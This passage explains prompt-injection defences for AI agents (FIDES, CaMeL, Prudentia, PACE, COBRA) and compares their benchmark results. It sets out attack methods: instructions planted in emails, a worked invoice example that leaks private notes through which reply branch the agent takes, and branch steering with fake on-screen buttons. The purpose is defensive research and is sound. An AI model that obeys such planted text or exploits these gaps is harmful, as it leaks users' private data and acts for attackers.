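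AgentDojo's strongest standard attack succeeded 152 times against the undefended GPT-4o agent and never against FIDES with policy checks. It succeeded 21 times against FIDES without the checks, because the planner could open a variable and read the planted text. These counts follow a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with policy checks, which Costa and colleagues did not count as real injections. The benchmark counts some attacks as successful if the agent attempts a call, even if the policy blocks it. Other attacks aim for something the policy permits, such as a calendar entry with no guests. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though an attacker could still achieve a goal the policy allows.

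The policies also had unusually accurate labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so they could not miss a source those attacks used. They also assigned one of three policies to each of 27 tools. A company would have to label fields and assign policies without knowing the attacks in advance. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring some labels, such as by treating an email's sender and recipients as its readers, though they note that people may have shared the email more widely. They consider letting an injection detector upgrade a document to trusted, but warn that relying on detectors can weaken the guarantee.

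The extra model calls also cost money. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and found that, in the median task, it used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent. FIDES also needs extra turns for its quarantined model. Its developers had not optimised FIDES, and suggest combining several questions into one.

### When the next step depends on the email

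If the user had said "do whatever Bob asks in his last email", no planner could write the steps without knowing what is in the email. Costa and colleagues call such tasks data dependent. They make up more than 40% of AgentDojo's banking and Slack tasks by the researchers' classification, but at most 10% of its travel and workspace tasks. A typical banking task is to read a bill and pay it. The policies block many of these payments because an attacker could use a bill to direct the agent in the same way.

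CaMeL's planner can prepare for different outcomes only by writing the branches in advance. It also needs the form of every tool's output before seeing any. AgentDojo's original tool descriptions omit this information, so *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, had to add it to get reasonable results. The paper describes this as a modest, one-time job.

FIDES also lets its planner open a variable and read it. The planner's context then becomes untrusted, and the policies restrict its later calls much as a session-wide rule would. To limit this, the planner can ask the quarantined model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to hold an instruction, so an operator may let the planner read it and still act. The attacker can still make the answer wrong, and ten such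 questions would give the attacker ten bits of influence. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so the results do not show how many otherwise blocked tasks it would let the agent complete.

Several of the same researchers later built Prudentia, a planner that takes into account which calls its policies will block. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes its implementation on top of FIDES. Prudentia has to justify opening a variable before it does so, and it can ask the user to endorse the contents as trusted. If an email contains ten errands, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

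Kolluri and colleagues also object to the usual way of measuring how much these defences hinder an agent. They argue that an agent without such a defence should ask a person before every consequential action, so it is unfair to compare FIDES working alone with an ordinary agent without counting the approvals the ordinary agent needs. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without needing any approval. The model was o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

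| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent that must ask before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

This is a good argument for a company that actually requires approval. It is weaker for the many Claude Code users who have turned approval prompts off, because they would compare FIDES with an agent that never asks for approval.

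Endorsement also relies heavily on one decision by the user. If the user skims the email and misses the planted paragraph, FIDES will treat the attacker's text as trusted in every later call. Kolluri and colleagues assume that a person would notice and stop harmful actions an injection caused. That assumption seems optimistic, given how Anthropic's testers handled approval prompts.

### False answers that change no call

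An attacker can also corrupt what the agent says without changing its calls. If the user asks for a summary of three emails, an attacker can use one of them to tell the quarantined model to return an empty summary. One AgentDojo attack gets the agent to recommend a particular destination. FIDES does not try to prevent this. Costa and colleagues note that the text still carries its untrusted label, so an application could warn the user or block the text, although blocking could make the assistant much less useful.

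A false answer can do more harm when it is sent to someone else. According to *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), a reply drafted by the quarantined model could contain encoded private data or new instructions aimed at the user's coworkers. A reader check can stop the encoded data from reaching someone who isn't allowed to read the original, but it doesn't block an instruction that contains nothing private. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) accept the same limit for a related design, which can block emails the user isn't allowed to send but can't block a harmful email the user is allowed to send.

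### Leaks through the branch taken

Labels follow data from one value to another. They can miss information that affects only which part of a program runs. Suppose a supplier emails a user about an invoice, and the agent consults the user's private notes before it replies:

```
overdue = ask_quarantined("Is this invoice overdue?", email, notes)
if overdue:
    send_email(to=supplier, body="We will pay this week.")
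else:
    send_email(to=supplier, body="We will pay on the due date.")
```

The supplier plants an instruction to answer yes exactly when the notes mention a merger. The planner wrote both possible replies before the program ran, so neither contains anything from the notes. If the labels follow only data, both replies are labeled trusted and public, so the policy allows them. But the supplier can tell from the reply whether the notes mention a merger. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* constructs a leak of this kind against a planner with CaMeL-style labels.

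Each reply carries very little data, as does the scheduling assistant's choice of slot. But one bit is enough to confirm a rumour, and the attacker can send another invoice next month to get another reply.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge the gap and state exactly what FIDES guarantees instead, a property called explicit secrecy. Let *g* be the combined effect of the calls on one path. Explicit secrecy requires that

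if *d*₁ =ᴸ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) =ᴸ *g*(*d*₂),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are two possible states of the stored data and =ᴸ means that they agree on everything public. In other words, the private data must not change the public result of a given path. The invoice program passes, because each path always sends the same sentence. The definition never compares one path with the other, which is where the leak is.

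They accept these leaks for a practical reason: to rule them out as well, FIDES would essentially have to forbid any public action after a private read, which would bring back the session-wide rule. Pandey and colleagues likewise note that tracking control flow would block nearly every later disclosure, harmless or not. An operator can still avoid the worst cases by not letting a plan branch on private data when an outsider will see the result.

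Branches also let an attacker influence what the agent does. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner cannot predict what the screen will show, so it writes many branches in advance, and a second model reports what is there. An attacker can add a fake button to a page to lead the agent into a dangerous branch of its own plan, which the paper calls branch steering. This adds no calls to the plan, but a plan with more branches gives the attacker more calls to choose from.

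*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, a defence that checks the agent's web requests and MCP calls. COBRA uses approved maps of a website to tell apart operations on the same site, which the host list in Cowork could not do. It is still an open question how COBRA could judge what free text means or whether a valid request hides a harmful effect.

### Tests on newer models, and PACE

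Two groups ran CaMeL again in 2026. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) first used a selection of existing test cases, where no attack succeeded even without a defence because the underlying model was recent. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, the lowest rate of any defence tested. But CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the tasks, while another defence completed 90% and let 7.5% of attacks through. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests there were about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have let one attack through and the other defence three.

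The second test comes from *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an October paper that proposes a competing design. The test includes AgentDyn, a newer benchmark whose tasks, according to *StepGuard* (2026), are longer, require planning along the way and contain helpful instructions from third parties. In each cell below, the first figure is the success rate of the most effective group of attacks and the second is the share of tasks completed.

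| Benchmark and model | No defence | CaMeL | PACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% / 62.6% | 0.3% / 35.1% | 0% / 59.7% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% / 75.7% | 28.1% / 60.0% | 5.1% / 75.3% |
| AgentDojo, gpt-5.6-luna | 100% / 73.8% | 36.1% / 57.0% | 8.1% / 72.1% |
| AgentDyn, Qwen-3.8-27B | 32.5% / 63.4% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 60.5% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19.5% / 65.0% | 5.5% / 3.8% | 0.1% / 63.6% |
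| AgentDyn, gpt-5.6-luna | 19.5% / 74.8% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 73.6% |

CaMeL's near-zero completion on AgentDyn is expected, because its planner must finish its program before reading anything. Its attack rates on AgentDojo are harder to explain. Planted text may not have added any calls, since an attacker can also succeed by changing an argument or causing a false answer, and a loose policy would let more of these attacks through. The undefended rates near 100% are also surprising for 2026 models, given the zero in the other test.

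Two groups disagree more sharply about FIDES. On WASP, a benchmark of browsing tasks on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Li and colleagues report that attacks succeeded against FIDES between 24% and 40% of the time, more often than against the undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues report no successful attacks on Prudentia in the same benchmark and say FIDES performs similarly. The groups used different models, but the guarantee is not supposed to depend on the model, so the most likely explanation is that they labelled the pages or wrote the policies differently. Each group was also testing its own system against a rival or a predecessor. The disagreement suggests that installing FIDES without careful labels may give an operator little protection.

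PACE lets the model read everything and checks each call in two ways just before it runs. The first check builds a graph of how data has moved through the session and looks for a path from private or untrusted data to an unsafe action. The second converts the user's request into a list of permitted effects and compares the call with it. Planted text cannot extend this list, because PACE derives it only from the authenticated request.

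Li and colleagues tested the checks separately on a smaller set of AgentDojo cases with the Qwen model. Either check alone reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to zero. But the agent completed 76.8% of its tasks with neither check, 64.6% with only the request check, and 13.6% with only the path check. The path check probably suffers from label creep, as session-wide rules do.

To avoid that loss, the version of PACE in the experiments can restore a call that the path check blocked if the request check accepts it. This keeps the agent useful, but the proof that PACE cuts every recorded path from private data to an unsafe action applies only to a stricter version, without restored calls, that Li and colleagues did not test. The proof also excludes connections that the graph does not record, such as those through private text that the model has paraphrased.

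Li and colleagues also tested PACE against an adaptive attacker on 30 AgentDojo cases in which the attacker's goal lay outside the user's request. No attacks succeeded, compared with 21 without a defence, although with so few cases the true success rate could be as high as 11%. The request to send Bob his document would be a harder test, because it authorises emailing Bob a document but the agent can learn which one only from the email it reads.
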